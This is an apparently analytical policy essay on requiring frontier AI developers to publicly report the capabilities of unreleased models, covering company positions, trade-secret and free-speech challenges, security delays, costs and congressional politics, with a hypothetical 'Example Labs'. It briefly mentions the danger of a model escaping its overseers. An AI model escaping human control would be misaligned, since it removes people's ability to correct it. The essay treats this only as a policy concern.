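Requiring companies to publish their safety policies has broad support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

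A company can sincerely support a law on safety policies and oppose one on capability reports. A safety policy only describes what the company plans to do if a model becomes dangerous, while a capability report shows whether it has such a model.

Anthropic has offered the most detailed support for a transparency law. Its paper *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025, proposed that the law require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards, and forbid them to lie about their compliance. System cards would be due when a company deployed a model. Anthropic now publishes much more about its internal work, including the share of its research that Claude leads, and Amodei wants the law to provide for embedded evaluators. Those evaluators could learn about unreleased models, but embedding them is different from requiring Anthropic to announce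 each model itself.

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws if they worked with the government voluntarily. By September 2026 it was calling for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Hashim and colleagues report that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, have also called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". A standard for human control would address the danger that a model escapes its overseers, but the public would not learn from it alone which people were in control or what they controlled. Brockman is also a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group founded in 2025 that campaigns for light national rules instead of differing state ones.

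Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei's call in September for slower development, according to WLRN. In early 2025 he had suggested pairing an international research centre for AGI with a body like the IAEA that would watch for unsafe projects. Such a body would have to look for undeclared systems, so his suggestion is closer to capability reporting than most company proposals. But he raised the idea in interviews, and Google has not turned it into a commitment to report its own unreleased models.

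Meta has been the most sceptical of the four. When it declined to sign the European Code of Practice in 2025, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. That year Meta set up political committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry. Yet it signed the White House accord and gave METR access to its best internal model, so it seems to object more to legal duties than to letting outsiders examine its models.

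The administration has opposed state requirements that developers publish even their safety policies. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and let whistleblowers sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House called it an "unfixable bill" in February 2026, and it died in the state senate after passing a House committee without dissent. In March the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and opposed any new federal rulemaking body. In September Trump suggested that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

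At the same time, the administration wants to see the models itself. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current practice of approving models before release. The President's position is therefore compatible with the government knowing a good deal about the models, as long as the public does not. This combination is the least reassuring one for citizens who worry that a company and the White House could keep a secret together.

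### Trade secrets and compelled speech

A developer could challenge a reporting law in court by arguing that its unreleased models are trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay a company for disclosing them. Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides. The Court found that Monsanto had a claim over data submitted while the law promised confidentiality. It had no claim over data submitted after the law changed, because Monsanto then knew the government might disclose the data and submitted it anyway to get permission to sell the pesticides.

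That bargain would support a rule for models that companies want to sell, especially under a licensing law like MONITOR. It gives less support to a rule covering Model L, because Example Labs isn't asking the government for anything. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat the ability to sell an ordinary product, in that case raisins, as a special benefit that the government could trade for property. A court might say the same about a company using its own software on its own computers.

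Example Labs would still have to show that a test score is a trade secret, even though the score would not tell a rival how to build the model. If the claim succeeded, the usual remedy would be payment, not an order to stop the disclosure. The objection is much stronger against *AI 2040*'s proposal to publish almost all algorithms, which rivals could use directly. Ball and Kokotajlo's distinction between capabilities and methods is therefore useful legally as well as politically.

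The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak, but courts more readily allow laws that require them to disclose facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to include factual and uncontroversial information in its advertising if the burden is reasonable. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. The court thought the law forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

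Consider three statements that a law might require from Example Labs:

- "Model K solved 58% of the problems with the standard harness." This is a fact that an auditor can check.
- "We could not rule out that Model K is at the Critical level." This reports a judgement, but under published criteria.
- "Model K poses a serious danger to the public." This is an opinion that the company may not hold, and a court would probably be most suspicious of a law that required it.

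A capability report consists mostly of statements like the first, so it should be easier to defend in court than the risk assessments that most existing laws focus on. The protection is not certain, because *Zauderer* was about advertising, and a company that keeps a model to itself is not advertising it. A court might apply a stricter test and ask whether the government had a good enough reason for the requirement and could achieve its aim by compelling less speech. Congress could improve the law's chances by explaining in its text why legislators and voters need the information, and by requiring only a few figures.

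The AI industry has already tried both arguments in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, claiming that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling is only preliminary, but it gives supporters of capability reports some encouragement, because training data reveals more about a company's methods than a benchmark score does.

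### National security

Officials could argue that an announcement about Model L would tell foreign spies which company to target and help adversaries plan. Telling only the government would also give it time to fix weaknesses before criminals or foreign agencies learned that AI could find them.

Keeping disclosures private also hurts defenders, because most of the computers that need protection belong to people outside the government. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials could have received those disclosures in private, but the banks, hospitals and software companies that have to replace their encryption needed a reason to hurry. Knowing that a capability exists helps them prepare even if nobody tells them how it works.

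A law could allow a delay when a report would reveal a specific weakness. For example, Example Labs might be allowed to delay reporting Model L's hacking score for 60 days while it tells software makers about flaws the model found. It would still have to report the model's existence and research ability on time. Officials might try to use the exception for everything, so a judge or a bipartisan group in Congress should have to approve any delay beyond the fixed period. The executive branch should not make that decision alone because it may be party to the secret.

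### Cost and conflicting laws

Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a December debate that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said some might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. His examples included state laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do it.

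This is a problem for a small company that sells an AI product in 50 states, but it has little to do with frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, such a run takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run alone would cost nearly $140 million.

A capability report would cost far less. Testing Model K took 24 people five weeks, or about 2.3 years of one person's work. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, each report would cost about $1.2 million, and four a year would cost about $4.6 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the state laws, that is under 1% of revenue, and much of the testing would happen anyway. A company with no revenue would feel the cost more, but exempting it completely would also exempt Safe Superintelligence. A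 better rule would require a shorter report from such companies.

CCIA's chief economist estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast noted, the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, and a reporting rule for half a dozen companies would be a tiny part of those.

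Conflict with state law has become less of an obstacle to the federal bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers about risk transparency, audits and incidents. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected to proposals for a three-year freeze on state laws, saying three years is "a lifetime in AI". Trahan's revision instead sets a federal minimum that states may exceed.

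Schruers could reasonably answer that a federal minimum leaves companies with different rules in different states. Congress could fix this for capability reports by writing one form and encouraging states to accept it. A state that wanted more information could ask for an additional page. Companies would find this easier than preparing separate assessments for California, New York and Illinois, and the public could compare the reports.

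The President can't repeal state laws on his own. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving some federal broadband money. That may discourage states from passing new laws, but it would take a judge or Congress to override a law already passed.

### Why promises between competitors are weak

Schiff said at a technology summit in October that voluntary safeguards face "too much of a collective action problem", as MeriTalk reported. A company that keeps a burdensome promise may fall behind one that doesn't, and each knows the others are also tempted to break theirs. Capability reporting has the same problem, since a company that publishes alone gets nothing in return from its rivals.

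Google and OpenAI both fell short of a reporting promise to the Biden White House without renouncing it. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, having decided that an experimental release could come before the report. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, explaining that it was not a frontier model. Companies could make such decisions even more easily under a promise to report on internal models, because outsiders would not know that the models existed.

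Anthropic openly changed a much more important commitment. In earlier safety policies, it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This may well be right, and it makes such pledges hard to rely on, because a promise that depends on competitors' behaviour is likely to fail when competition is most intense.

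A promise shared by several companies could fail quickly. Suppose that each of the five AI developers that signed the White House accord has a 5% chance per quarter of finding a strong reason to break a promise, and that once one breaks it, the others feel free to do the same. The chance that the promise survives for a year is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and for two years about 13%. The 5% figure is invented, and real companies might tolerate one defection, but adding companies or time makes failure more likely in any such arrangement.

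Voluntary action has still achieved a lot, producing METR's pilot, Anthropic's research figures and OpenAI's early warning about Astra's hacking skills. All three came from companies willing to disclose, so they are a useful guide to what a law could require. They provide little evidence of how a company would behave once it had decided to hide its best system.

Penalties would deter violations only if they were large enough and somebody could detect the violations. A law would also help companies that want to be open, because they could publish without worrying that their rivals were staying quiet. Some AI executives may support regulation for this reason.

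### What the November elections changed

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. From January the new majorities can decide which bills get hearings and votes, but the party has not settled who will control AI legislation. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

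Any bill that has not become law expires when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the three bills will have to reintroduce them under the new majority. In the Senate, a bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which means at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supports it.

Trump will remain President until January 2029 and can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If everyone voted, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. Even if a bill became law, the President's Commerce Secretary would carry it out.

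Congress can also compel disclosure without the President's signature. A committee chair can summon the head of Example Labs to testify under oath about what its most capable model is, when staff started using it and how much research it does. This testimony would amount to a capability report, and the witness could be prosecuted for lying. The Constitution would protect a member of Congress who learned a secret this way and revealed it in a committee or on the floor. Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a hearing in 1971, and the Supreme Court later held that prosecutors could not question him about it.

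Subpoenas are a poor substitute for regular reports because a congressional committee has to suspect something before it knows whom to ask. The Justice Department also decides whether to prosecute a witness who lies or refuses to appear, so a company with the President's protection would have less to fear. Congress can sue instead, but lawsuits are slow. After the White House told its former counsel Don McGahn to ignore a House subpoena in 2019, the committee waited two years for his testimony. A private company would have fewer legal grounds for refusing, but if AI were doing most of its research, testimony delayed by even two months might come too late.

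States may act before Congress does. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. In Republican Utah, Fiefia plans to bring back the bill that the White House opposed. For the bill to help guard against secret AGI, he would need to add a requirement that companies publicly report what their unreleased models can do.
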